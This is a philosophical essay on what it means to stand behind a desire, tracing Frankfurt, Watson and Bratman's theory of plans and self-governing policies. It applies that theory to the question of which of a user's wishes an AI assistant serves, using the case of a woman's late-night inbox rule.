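# Plans and Self-Governing Policies as What an AI Assistant Should Respect

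## What it means to stand behind a desire

In the philosophy of action, to identify with a desire is to stand behind it, as opposed to merely being moved by it. An angry person, for example, can badly want to say something cruel and disown that desire at the same time. Philosophers have debated since the early 1970s what identification consists in. One influential answer, from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, is that it depends on a person's standing policies about what to count as a reason. The question now matters in practice because people hand errands, reminders and decisions to AI assistants, and their developers must decide which of a person's desires the assistants should act on.

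Suppose Ruth reads her work email in bed and sleeps badly because of it. Last week she told her assistant not to show her the inbox after ten at night, even if she asked. Tonight at midnight she asks to see it.

"Do what the user wants" does not settle what the assistant should do here, because Ruth wants two things that she cannot both have. Her request is sincere, clear, and newer than the instruction it conflicts with. But she gave that instruction with requests like tonight's in mind, so its age is hardly a reason to ignore it, and she may still agree with it as she types. The assistant should not automatically follow the older instruction either. Perhaps a colleague went into hospital this evening and Ruth has to find out who is covering the morning, a situation she never considered when she made the rule.

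Researchers use the term alignment target for whatever developers mean an AI system to serve, such as a person's instructions, their preferences, their wellbeing, or the policies they endorse. These targets conflict in the case of Ruth's midnight request, and much of the usual training favours following the request. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies get higher predicted scores. They also use other signals, such as written principles and tasks with checkable answers, but a rating of this kind records only what someone thought of a reply at the time. Ruth at midnight would probably rate the reply that opens her inbox highly, and developers learn her opinion at breakfast only if somebody asks for it. These ratings use approval in the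 moment as a proxy for endorsement, and judging how good a proxy it is requires an account of what endorsement is.

### Desires about desires

Most later work starts from Harry Frankfurt's account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt begins by noting that we learn little from being told only that someone wants to do something. This can be true even if they feel nothing at the prospect, believe they do not want to do it, would prefer to do something else, or would rather die. He therefore distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from what he calls a person's will, which is the first-order desire that moves them, or would move them, all the way to acting. If Ruth gets into her inbox tonight, her will is the desire to read the mail, whatever else she wanted at the time.

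People also have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt calls these second-order desires, the first level in a hierarchy of higher-order desires, and he thinks no other animal forms them. Some are only desires to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to know from the inside what craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't take it if the craving came. Other second-order desires are about which desire a person acts on. A man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that gets him to the desk. He wants that desire to be his will. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and only this kind of second-order desire bears on identification.

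Frankfurt's best-known example of volitions compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. By forming that volition, Frankfurt says, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the other, which is why he can say without absurdity that a force not his own makes him take the drug. The second addict may feel the same conflicting desires, but it never occurs to him to care which one wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, though a wanton can be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug.

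For Frankfurt, volitions need not be moral, and a person may form them without serious thought. They don't require a struggle either, since some people who want to be kind simply are. Still, his account seems to imply that Ruth's assistant should serve her wish for a night's sleep, because that is the desire she wants to act on.

### One more contender

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked whether a person could also be a wanton about their second-order desires, having them without caring which prevails. On Frankfurt's account, a person sides with one desire against another by having a volition about the first that is of a higher order than any they have about the second. But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and nothing about being second-order rules out the indifference that the wanton addict has toward first-order desires. In that case, adding the volition to the conflict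 is "just to increase the number of contenders", as Watson wrote, and does not decide the conflict.

Ruth wants to read the mail, but she also wants that desire not to prevail. The second desire is about the first, but it is hard to see how that alone could make it any more hers. Suppose her wish to be someone who is asleep by eleven came from years of her mother's remarks, and when she thinks it over she sees no reason for it. It would still be a desire about a desire. Watson describes a similar case, though he uses it to separate wanting from valuing. A person raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. A scruple can be as foreign to someone as a craving, so an assistant could not assume that Ruth stands behind the stricter of her two wishes.

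Adding a third-order desire, a wish to have the wish to be asleep by eleven, doesn't repair the account, because the same question comes up about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and wrote that nothing in theory limits the series. He thought that only common sense and perhaps fatigue keep people from continuing it, and that doing so would be "humanization run wild" and would tend to destroy the person. His solution was that a decisive commitment ends the regress. When a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If asked whether he wants to want to want this, he can properly answer that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thought it did not much matter whether one describes this as an endless series of confirming desires or says that asking about them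 becomes pointless.

Watson argued that if decisive commitment to a desire just means refusing to consider still higher-order desires, the stopping place is arbitrary, and a person could as well have stopped one order lower. If it means something more, then the commitment, not the hierarchy, explains what it is to stand behind a desire, and a person could commit directly to a course of action without forming any higher-order desires. Watson believed that people usually proceed this way. They ask which course is most worth taking, sometimes among options they had no prior desire for, and their reasons for choosing it are also reasons to want the corresponding desire to be the one they act on. On this view, second-order volitions exist, but as by-products of a judgement about what to do.

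The first half of this argument is very hard to answer. The second half is a claim about how people typically deliberate, and Ruth's instruction last week is a partial exception to it, because she foresaw a desire and told the assistant how to treat it when it came. Reflection on her own motives mattered there, so it would be a mistake to leave such reflection out of the account, even though Watson shows that it cannot be the source of authority.

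In "Free Agency", Gary Watson proposes that a person's values have the authority to settle which desires the person stands behind. These values are the principles and ends that someone would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together they form what he calls the person's standpoint, a word now used more widely for whatever set of attitudes settles where a person stands on a practical question. A person can want something without valuing it at all. A squash player in the middle of a humiliating defeat may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

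Watson also gives a reason why the questioning should stop at values. A person can disown some of their principles only from the standpoint of others they keep, so they would have no standpoint from which to disown them all. The regress therefore stops at a whole system of attitudes instead of at some particular order of desire. This is an improvement, but it leaves two gaps. First, Watson himself observed that some desires make a thing seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. At midnight Ruth may sincerely judge that reading her mail is the responsible thing to do. Second, people commit themselves even where their judgement of what is good does not settle the matter. A review of Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites Sartre's young Frenchman, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He may stand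 firmly behind his choice without believing that the other was worse.

### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt responded to Watson's criticism in his later essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, conceding that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". His new account depends on whether the person is undivided. Someone is wholehearted about a desire when they are resolutely on its side, and no other, in any conflict within them. Frankfurt compared the decision that makes someone wholehearted to checking a sum. A person who has gone over the figures and is confident that another check would give the same total can stop without stopping arbitrarily, and a person can stop questioning a desire in the same way.

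Frankfurt went further in a still later essay, *The Faintest Passion*, where he described the questioning as ending in satisfaction. To be satisfied with a desire is to have no restlessness about it and no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is a condition of the mind as a whole. Because it consists in an absence, it adds no new attitude that could itself be questioned, so the series ends. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of these articles, noticed that their emphasis had shifted from which first-order desires belong to a person to which higher-order elements the person identifies with, the point on which Watson had pressed Frankfurt.

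Peeters grants that both of Frankfurt's later attempts solve the regress problem, but denies that they give sufficient grounds for personhood. The difficulty here is that a person can have no inner conflict about a desire without endorsing it. In *Identification* (2009), lecture notes for an MIT course, Holton reads the wholeheartedness essay as treating identification as a kind of acceptance, which a person can extend to a desire without endorsing it. Two years on, for example, Ruth might be reading her mail at midnight every night. She used to fight the habit but no longer has the energy. She feels no resistance to it and has no interest in changing, yet it would be odd to say that she now stands behind it.

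Frankfurt anticipated something like this. He required that the absence of restlessness come from the person's own understanding and evaluation of their condition, so that mere numbness would not qualify. But Ruth may understand her condition well and be too tired to mind it. And if the evaluation separates her from someone who is truly satisfied, then the evaluation gives the desire its authority, as Watson held.

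The test is also too strict. Many people keep a resolution, and would defend it, while part of them still wishes otherwise. Ruth would hardly have needed to give the assistant an instruction if she were wholehearted about her evenings. Frankfurt warned in 1971 that a severe enough conflict among someone's second-order desires leaves them a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move them, and Frankfurt (2005) still described inner division as a threat to wellbeing that causes ambivalence and a nagging dissatisfaction with oneself. Feldman and Hazlett argue against him in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, using cases in which ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. Their cases challenge wholeheartedness as an ideal and do not directly refute it as a definition of identification, but they make it less plausible that a divided person has simply failed to take a stand.

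### The question Bratman takes up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) entry compares governing oneself with governing a country. When ministers or generals dictate to a president, an observer can identify two decision-makers and say which is bullying the other. The problem is harder within one person, partly because there is no second party. An account of when a motive bullies someone must therefore also explain where that person stands. The entry lists several attitudes that might settle this, including the highest-order desires of Frankfurt's early work, Watson's evaluative judgements, and a person's longer-term plans.

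The last of these is Bratman's. According to the review of *Structures of Agency*, he accepts Watson's objection as it applies to a hierarchy made only of desires. A desire does not gain agential authority (the status of an attitude whose guidance of action counts as the person's own guidance) by being about another desire. But Bratman still sees a place for reflection on one's own motives, and he asks whether some other kind of attitude, with a different role in a person's life, could sit at the higher level. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt had said that for simplicity he would deal only with wanting and would neglect "related phenomena such as choices and decisions". Bratman starts from what that footnote leaves out. His candidate is a kind of intention, a policy about how to weigh considerations in one's own deliberation. To succeed where the second-order desire failed, it must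 have authority over what a person does without a further attitude to certify it.

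## Plans, policies and self-governing policies

Bratman developed his planning theory of intention years before he applied it to identification. He designed it to explain why people decide now what they will do later, and he set it out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A rival view reduced an intention to some combination of desire and belief. On that view, to intend to fly home on Sunday is roughly to want to do so and to expect that one will.

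Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives a reason to think that intentions are not just desires. If he knows he doesn't have time today to both play basketball and finish a paper, he can still rationally want to do both, but he can't rationally intend to do both. Unlike a desire, an intention, as he understands it, is a commitment that settles what a person will do and limits what else they can sensibly plan.

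### How a plan shapes later thinking

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding things in advance. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they have to act, so they do better to think beforehand and act on the result. They also have to coordinate with other people and with themselves on other days. For example, his spouse can meet him at the airport only if he has decided when he is flying.

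That flight is his main example. He is staying in a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, since he hasn't decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. But it settles whether he will go home on Sunday, so he can stop thinking about that. It also gives him a new problem, how to reach the airport, and only options that would solve it are relevant. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can rule it out without asking what it costs. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit, and he has to weigh speed and convenience against cost only for those two.

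In Bratman's account, plans settle practical questions, raise further questions about how to carry them out, and limit which answers are acceptable. Ordinary desires still matter, but within a framework set by earlier decisions. For Bratman, the traveller's earlier decision affects which reasons the traveller needs to consider, but it is not a reason for flying in the way that missing one's family is.

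Plans can have gaps in time and in detail. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who plans to lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, go to a meeting and then fetch her child from school. She has planned nothing between the meeting and the school run, and she hasn't decided which route to take to get the book or how to pay for it. Plans are also hierarchical, with smaller plans inside larger ones, and a person can change a smaller one while keeping the larger. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still plans to earn her law degree.

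### Consistency, coherence and stability

Plans do this job only if people keep them in order, which Bratman describes as following a set of rational norms. The norm of consistency requires that a person's intentions fit together into a single plan that they could carry out if their beliefs were true. Someone who intends to spend all her cash at lunch cannot sensibly intend to pay cash for a book afterwards, though she can still intend to buy the book, because she may use a card.

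Bratman tests this norm with a pair of linked video games. A player steers one missile with each hand, each towards its own target, and knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. Playing both games gives him a better chance of hitting one target, so aiming at both is sensible. If aiming at a target required intending to hit it, he would have two intentions he knew were incompatible, and his sensible strategy would count as irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can try to do something, and even do it intentionally, without intending it in the strict sense. People therefore intend fewer things than they aim at, and far fewer than they want.

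Means-end coherence is the norm that a person must fill in the gaps in a plan by the time they believe the next step requires it. Until then, the plan can stay partial. On Wednesday, the traveller can leave open how he will get to the airport. But if he still intends to fly on Sunday evening, believes he must choose a ride by five, and has not chosen one by then, his plans are incoherent.

The norm of stability requires people not to keep reopening what they have settled. Suppose a man has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and when he arrives he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report, which gives the person no general reason to go ahead if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because reconsidering takes effort.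 The man would have to compare the alternatives again and check them against whatever he has already arranged around the theatre, and this could outweigh the benefit of a slightly better evening. So he can reasonably buy the ticket even if he would reasonably have gone elsewhere had he stopped to think. But someone who learns that they cannot do what they planned must reconsider.

An agent with unlimited powers of calculation could do without much of this. As Bratman and colleagues observe, it could perhaps work out the best available action at every instant. People can't, and the longer they deliberate, the more likely it is that the facts they started from have changed. They also know too little about the future for detailed long-range plans to be worth making. And they need others to be able to rely on them. If a person reconsiders every lunch appointment when something more attractive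 turns up, friends will stop going out of their way to make one.

These are good reasons for being a planner in general, but Niko Kolodny and other critics have asked why they should bind anyone on a particular occasion, and whether wanting consistent plans is more than a preference for mental tidiness. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) accepts that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain the force of the norms in a particular case, but adds that the norms track conditions of self-governance. To govern oneself at a time is to act under the guidance of one's standpoint, and a person whose plans conflict may have no clear standpoint on the matter. If Bratman is right, coherent planning is part of what it takes to endorse anything, which links planning to identification much more closely than its usefulness does.

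### Machines with intentions

Computer scientists took up the planning theory early. Bratman's 1988 paper with Israel and Pollack, who worked at the California research institute SRI International, presents a design for an artificial agent that represents its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Researchers call programs of this kind belief-desire-intention systems. One component proposes ways of completing the agent's partial plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter discards options that do not fit the existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. Because an agent that never looked beyond its plans would miss emergencies, Bratman and colleagues added an override. Under conditions fixed in advance, the agent suspends part of a plan and weighs it against a conflicting option, and it may then keep the plan. These conditions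 are hard to set because an oversensitive agent reconsiders constantly and an insensitive one misses serious changes. According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented system of the family was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987.

In these systems the machine had the intentions, and the designers wanted it to act sensibly with limited time. Ruth's assistant is instead supposed to respect her plans, and this affects how stable those plans should be. In 1992 Bratman suggested that a designer can give a machine whichever habits of reconsideration work best over the long run, even if the machine then sometimes keeps a plan that it would obviously do better to drop. A person who wants reasons for her particular acts as well as for her habits cannot accept this so easily, because in keeping such a plan she would be, as he puts it, worshipping a habit. An assistant that held Ruth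 to her plans would have to meet the standard for a person, since she would have to live with its decisions and could ask for its reasons.

### Policies and exceptions to them

A policy is a general intention that covers a recurring kind of situation. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman describes someone who likes wine with dinner, wants to work afterwards, and adopts a policy of having only one glass. Ruth's instruction about her inbox also expresses a policy. It affects her thinking much as the flight affected the traveller's. At half past ten she doesn't have to consider whether to look, and she has to work out how to keep to the policy, including how her team can reach her in a crisis.

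The traveller's plan is finished once he is home, but a policy keeps applying to situations that the person did not foresee. Ruth may therefore need to set hers aside for a night without giving it up. If she opens the inbox on the night her colleague goes into hospital, she blocks the policy's application to that one case. Her reason for looking is specific to that night. She still intends to stay out of her inbox after ten, and will do so the next day without deciding again. If she abandoned the policy, she would no longer have that intention about future nights. She could also revise the policy by adding a standing exception for emergencies, which would make sense if she were blocking it every month for the same reason.

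Blocking a policy takes more than wanting to do otherwise. Bratman thinks that having a policy creates a presumption in favour of following it. The presumption means that departing from the policy needs justification, but it is not itself a further reason to follow the policy. A colleague's being in hospital is easily justification enough. The wine drinker has a weaker case. In the middle of dinner he prefers a second glass to stopping, just this once, though he still prefers a general pattern of one glass to a general pattern of two. He means to keep his policy and wants an exemption only for tonight. But nothing about tonight is special, and he adopted the policy because he knew that evenings like this would come.

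### Policies about what to count as a reason

The one-glass policy is about an act, but a person can also have a policy about the deliberation that comes before an act. Bratman's account of identification depends on policies of this second kind. A self-governing policy is a policy about what to count as a reason in one's own deliberation and how much weight to give it. For example, a man may have a policy of giving his desire for revenge no weight when he decides how to treat a rival. He still feels the desire, but on Bratman's account he does not identify with it. Self-governing policies draw together what *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) treats as core features of adult human agency: people reflect on their motives, plan, and see themselves as agents who carry projects through over time.

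In an invented example of such a policy, a hospital offers a nurse an extra shift on Thursday evening. The pay counts for +8 and the lost evening with her daughter for −6. A large bill arrived this morning, so today the pay motivates her at its full weight of 1, while the evening has a weight of only 0.5. Her policy is to give pay a weight of 0.5 and evenings with her daughter a weight of 1.

| Weights | Pay (+8) | Lost evening (−6) | Total | Decision |
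|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pull | 1 × 8 = 8 | 0.5 × −6 = −3 | +5 | Accept |
| Her policy | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 1 × −6 = −6 | −2 | Decline |

The facts about the shift are the same in both rows, but how much each fact counts differs, so better information about the shift would not help her choose between the rows.

The policy doesn't commit her to declining every shift. If the hospital offered double pay, +16, her weights would give 8 − 6 = +2, and she would accept. If her daughter were away on a school trip and the evening were worth only −1, she would accept at ordinary pay, since 4 − 1 = +3. Neither would be an exception, because she would be applying the same weights to different facts. She would be blocking the policy if she changed the weights for one occasion. With the rent due on Friday, for instance, she might decide to count pay in full this week, which gives 8 − 6 = +2, and go back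 to her usual weights next week.

People don't deliberate with exact numbers, and Bratman's theory doesn't require them to. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious worry about how such policies apply to desires, using the example of revenge. A vengeful man might reason that he wants revenge and that a certain act would get it, so he will do it. He might also treat revenge itself as justifying the act, without considering his desire. Bratman holds that a policy of not treating the desire as a reason excludes both ways of reasoning. The reviewer is sceptical, because a policy about the desire doesn't obviously apply to a man who never takes his desire into account. The man could avoid this problem by making his policy about revenge, as the nurse's policy is about pay and evenings. He would then have an attitude about his own reasoning instead of his desires, which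 is a looser hierarchy than Frankfurt's. That seems a minor concession, since Watson's complaint was that people mostly deliberate about what to do and not about what they want.

### Other things that look like a policy

The nurse might turn down the shift without having any such policy. She might only have a higher-order desire that her desire to be at home win out over her desire for money. That desire doesn't commit her to anything. She could also wish she were someone who never turned down work, and have both wishes for years without being irrational. But if she had one policy of giving her evenings full weight and another of giving them half weight, she would violate the norm of consistency and have to drop or change one. A policy also requires her to find means, such as telling the roster manager not to ring about Thursdays, and she has reason not to reopen it whenever the phone rings.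 So adding a policy to a conflict of desires does more than add another competing attitude, though it takes a further argument to show that the policy speaks for her.

A value judgement is easier to distinguish. The nurse may sincerely believe that learning Portuguese and singing in a choir are good, yet give neither any weight when she decides what to do on Thursday. Bratman notes more generally that a person can judge many things to be good but bring only some of them into their practical reasoning.

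A plain rule of action, such as "no work mail after seven", determines what the nurse does without changing how much weight she gives to work. Under this rule she leaves her mail unread at eight, however important she thinks it is. If she instead had a policy of giving work little weight in the evening, she might read a message at eight when enough depended on it. The two kinds of policy often go together, because people normally base policies about acts on what they value, and a strict rule can save the nurse from having to weigh anything when she is tired. But someone could keep the same rule only because her doctor told her to, and still give work as much weight as ever when deciding where to live or which holidays to cancel.

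Behaviour alone can also mislead. If the nurse never takes extra shifts because she never reads the noticeboard where the hospital advertises them, she has a habit rather than a policy. If she read the board one day and signed up, she wouldn't be going against any intention. Or she might decline the shift, resentfully, because the hospital limits everyone's weekly hours. The limit removes an option but doesn't change how much she thinks the money should count. She can make the limit her own by adopting it as a policy, and the difference would show if she moved to a hospital without one.

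### Valuing one thing without judging it better

Bratman uses self-governing policies to explain what it is to value something. In the basic case, he says, a person values a thing when they have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that moves them to act. On this account, for the nurse to value her evenings with her daughter is for her to have such a policy about them. She is not at fault for valuing fewer things than she judges to be good, since, as Bratman remarks, there are too many goods and not enough time in a finite life.

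On Bratman's account, someone can also value one option more than another without thinking it better. If Sartre's young man adopts a policy of giving the needs of the Free French more weight than his mother's, he values those needs more in Bratman's sense, although he has not discovered that they matter more. Ordinary plans can work similarly, since people often settle on one of several equally attractive options and then organise their other plans around it.

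The nurse's arithmetic is a poor guide to cases like the young man's because it puts everything on one scale, where the smallest extra payment would break a tie. Bratman notes that when two options are not comparable, they may remain so even if one becomes somewhat better. A small rise in a soldier's pay would not settle the young man's question. His policy gives him a way to go on when comparing the options cannot settle what to do, and it is then hard to accuse him of ignoring his own judgement.

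The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that valuing can go beyond a person's beliefs about what is good, but asks how it can rationally conflict with them. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children together is more valuable than her own child's, and still value her own child's more. The reviewer does not see how her policy of giving her child extra weight can be rational, given what she believes. One reply is that her belief and her policy are about different things. Her belief is about how much the children's welfare matters impartially, and her policy is about how much weight to give it in her own decisions. She may well think that parents should favour their own children. This reply does not help when a person's judgement is itself about weights. If the nurse came to believe that she ought to count pay more heavily, perhaps because her daughter's schooling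 depended on it, but kept her old policy, the two would conflict, and the account of valuing alone would not resolve the conflict.

A person can also value something for one occasion only. In the wine example, Bratman describes the drinker's preference for a second glass as a singular commitment, an intention to give the glass more weight in his present reasoning only. The nurse who is drawn to the extra shift could be making a similar commitment. She might merely feel attracted to the money, or she might have decided to count it in full for this shift, which is a stand of a sort even if it lasts only until she answers the phone. Bratman thinks the drinker's general policy has the stronger claim to settle where he stands, because it organises his thought and action over time, while the singular commitment mainly structures what he thinks and does now.

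## Whether self-governing policies speak for the person

Many things organise a person's life without settling where that person stands. A mortgage can shape someone's decisions for twenty-five years and reveal very little about what they care about. To show that self-governing policies are different, Bratman relies on a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

### From identity over time to a standpoint

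In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied personal identity to memory. For Locke, a woman is the same person as the girl who once broke a window because she remembers breaking it. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) explains that philosophers who have revived this idea also count other psychological ties, particularly intentions. If a man decides in March to visit his sister in June, and goes because he decided to, that tie helps make him the same person in June as in March. Bratman starts from this broadly Lockean view, on which a person's identity over time consists at least partly in ties between their attitudes at different times.

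Bratman then claims that the function of plans and policies is to create such ties. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why intentions should matter more here than beliefs or desires, which can last just as long. Someone may believe for fifty years that Lima is the capital of Peru. Bratman answers that an attitude must also refer to the same person at another time, and must do so because of the kind of attitude it is. The belief about Lima does not refer to the believer at any other time. But someone who remembers breaking a window, in the relevant sense, remembers being the one who broke it, and someone who intends to go in June intends to be the one who goes. The man on the train understands his journey as carrying out that intention.

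A self-governing policy connects different times in a person's life and guides the reasoning behind their other decisions. The nurse turns down Thursday's shift because she decided long ago how much pay should count, and she will turn down other shifts for the same reason. Bratman concludes that when such a policy guides her deliberation, she is directing it herself, or, as philosophers put it, the policy speaks for her.

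He accepts the philosopher David Velleman's restriction that the account can't bring in the agent as something extra, who stands behind her attitudes and chooses among them. So the account can't explain what makes the policy the nurse's own by saying that she endorsed it in some further act, because it would then have to explain what makes that act her own.

### Satisfaction and the regress

Bratman adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy. He took the word "satisfied" from Frankfurt but made the condition more specific. The nurse is satisfied with her policy about pay if she has no other self-governing policy that conflicts with it, so an idle wish to be richer doesn't count against it. Millgram explains that a whim shouldn't be able to cancel a policy, so whatever challenges it has to lie as deep in the person's psychology as the policy does.

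He would also tighten the condition, because two policies can undermine each other even when their instructions don't conflict. Suppose a man has a policy of ignoring gossip and giving a certain charity's appeals great weight, and another policy, picked up from gossip, that also favours the charity. Under the first policy, he should disregard the second.

Bratman's account is meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt's. A policy has its authority because of what it does in the person's life, so it doesn't need a further policy above it, and the person is satisfied with it as long as it has no rival. Bratman also wants the policy to be reflexive, meaning that it supports its own role in deliberation. In Millgram's illustration, a university department's rule that procedural decisions require consensus is reflexive if there is a consensus in favour of the rule. Reflexivity alone does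 little to establish authority, since a tyrant can decree that everyone must obey his decrees, including that one. The account therefore depends mostly on the Lockean step, which bases a policy's authority on its role in the person's life.

### Whether tying a life together is enough

The philosopher Christopher Franklin argued in 2016 that an attitude can help maintain a person's identity over time without being one the person identifies with. An unwilling addict, for example, wants to inhale cocaine and hates wanting it. His craving is a desire partly because it disposes him to act, and so it too links earlier and later parts of his life. If supporting these Lockean ties were sufficient for identification, he would identify with his addiction, but he is alienated from it. Franklin considers whether the addict's mental life as a whole, rather than the isolated craving, might speak for him.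 He replies that a whole structure is not an attitude, and that Bratman's account gives this authority to attitudes.

Wallace's *Reasons, Policies, and the Real Self* (2014) questioned Bratman's account of identification, and Bratman built his 2017 reply to Franklin on his short answer to Wallace. Two features of Bratman's theory help distinguish the addict's craving from a self-governing policy. First, a craving can have effects over many years, but coordinating a life is the function of intentions, not cravings. Second, a self-governing policy is about what to count as a reason, while the addict's craving is about cocaine.

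The second feature matters more. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, imagines an unwilling addict who plans. On Monday he might work out how to have enough money by Friday, then arrange the rest of his week around meeting his dealer. These are full intentions, and they coordinate his actions in a way that a craving doesn't, yet Hinchman denies that they make the resulting actions attributable to him. Bratman can reply that the man is planning around his craving, much as he might plan around a bad knee, and that none of his plans is a policy of treating the drug as a reason.

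That is a good reply, but it changes the basis of the argument. The addict's plans and the nurse's policy both connect the parts of a life, so those connections cannot by themselves explain why only the policy has authority. The policy has authority because it also governs what counts in her deliberation. The connections still matter because they distinguish a policy from a higher-order desire, which can concern a person's motives and still come and go without organising anything.

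Hinchman has a broader doubt about the Lockean step. He argues that whether the same person performs an action from start to finish is a separate question from whether the action is a single exercise of self-governance. A man who begins a letter in a rage and finishes it calmly is the same person throughout, but it isn't obvious that he governed all of the writing.

Millgram calls the inference from "this policy holds me together" to "this policy speaks for me" Bratman's Master Move. He complains that Bratman introduces it as a natural conjecture and never properly argues for it. A cover holds a book together, but what is printed on it is not necessarily what the book says. Police help hold a state together, but only the legislature's spokesman speaks for the state, even when the police announce exactly the same thing. These comparisons damage Bratman's argument if it rests only on Lockean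 ties. They damage it less if it also rests on the policy's role in deliberation, because a policy about reasons is more like a law about what a court may consider than like a police force.

Millgram also offers an apparent direct counterexample. He imagines spending summer afternoons working out how he would deliberate if he became very rich. If a university asked him to fund a post, he would treat an embarrassing job title as a strong reason to give. He elaborates this policy for years, has no wish to change it, and would probably act on it out of inertia if the money ever came. The policy therefore ties his life together and concerns what to count as a reason, but it is a daydream and doesn't speak for him.

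The norms on intention give an answer to this. A daydreamer can enjoy one fantasy of endowing ridiculous professorships and another of giving every penny to hospitals without having to give up either, but he would be inconsistent if he adopted both as policies. He also doesn't have to prepare for the day when a university asks. Millgram describes a prediction of how the daydreamer would behave, without the commitment that makes something an intention.

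A remaining difficulty is that Bratman's argument relies on a Lockean theory of personal identity, which Franklin grants only for the sake of argument. Other philosophers think that a person is a living human animal, who continues to exist even if their memories and plans do not. Bratman could concede this and still say that planning ties are a large part of what it is to lead a life rather than merely stay alive. His argument would then lose some of its metaphysical force, since the ties would no longer help make someone the same person over time. It would still include the idea that a policy about reasons is central to how a person conducts their life, and most of the argument's plausibility seems to come from that idea.

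### When a policy and a judgement disagree

A nurse who keeps her old policy while believing that pay should count for more is the hardest case for Bratman's account, because he does not require a self-governing policy to express a judgement about what is good. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as giving them a reason while believing that it doesn't. If they can, they are only acting as if the desire gave them a reason, and it is hard to see how that makes the desire their own in any important sense. If they can't, having the policy seems to amount to believing that the desire does give them a reason, and Watson was right to look for authority in evaluative judgements.

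The dilemma is strong where a policy contradicts a person's judgement, but often the person has no judgement for it to contradict. The nurse may think that her evenings and her wages both matter and have no view about their exact weights. Her policy then adds to her beliefs without contradicting them. She isn't pretending when she gives the evenings full weight, because she thinks they matter. But the policy is more than a belief, because someone else could share all her beliefs about families and money and settle on different weights.

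Millgram doubts that policies adopted in this way can be sincere, because a person whose judgements leave a question open adopts a policy for convenience. He compares this with the honour codes of some American universities, which require a professor to treat a student's work as honest while a student board considers a charge of cheating. The arrangement settled a dispute between faculty and students in the 1930s, and the professor has no intention of changing it. He complies with it in every inference he makes, but he is still sure that the student cheated. Millgram thinks a life run on such policies would be a kind of playacting.

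But the professor acts as if something he believes to be false were true. Sartre's young man doesn't have to do that if he decides to give the Free French more weight than his mother. So the example doesn't defeat Bratman's account, but it supports restricting it so that a policy doesn't speak for a person when it conflicts with what they believe, on reflection, about their reasons. Watson would welcome this restriction, but it falls short of his view because it lets a person's judgement rule out a policy without requiring that the policy come from their judgement.

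Sayre-McCord and Smith propose a different account of which attitudes are a person's own. They separate how strongly someone believes or wants something from how well that attitude would survive experience, new information and reflection. A mother may be equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but nothing would change her mind about her son, even if the belief is wishful thinking. On their account, only the belief about her son is her own, because only that belief is characteristic of her. Likewise, an alcoholic's desire to drink may be so central to who she is that she couldn't sincerely disown it, however much she disapproves of it.

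This is a sensible account of what someone is like, but Bratman is asking a different question. Sayre-McCord and Smith allow that a hierarchical account such as his may correctly describe what a person willingly owns. The alcoholic can admit that drinking is a large part of who she is and still be right that she doesn't stand behind it.

### Acting for oneself without a policy

Suppose that Tomas, a carpenter, has very few policies. He takes the jobs he likes and sees his friends when he thinks of them. One Sunday a friend calls about a burst pipe, and Tomas leaves his lunch to help. He has never decided how much weight to give a friend's needs against his own lunch. Yet he stands behind his decision and would have been ashamed to stay at the table, so he isn't one of Frankfurt's wantons.

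De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues that people can be autonomous without self-governing policies, and Tomas seems to be an example. De Mello Ribeiro also finds a tension in Bratman's theory between the idea that autonomy involves agency extended over time and the idea that the demands of consistency, coherence and stability essentially realise it. Tomas's life suggests that agency might extend over time without depending on those demands. His friendships and his craft have continued for decades, although he has never had to check one policy against another.

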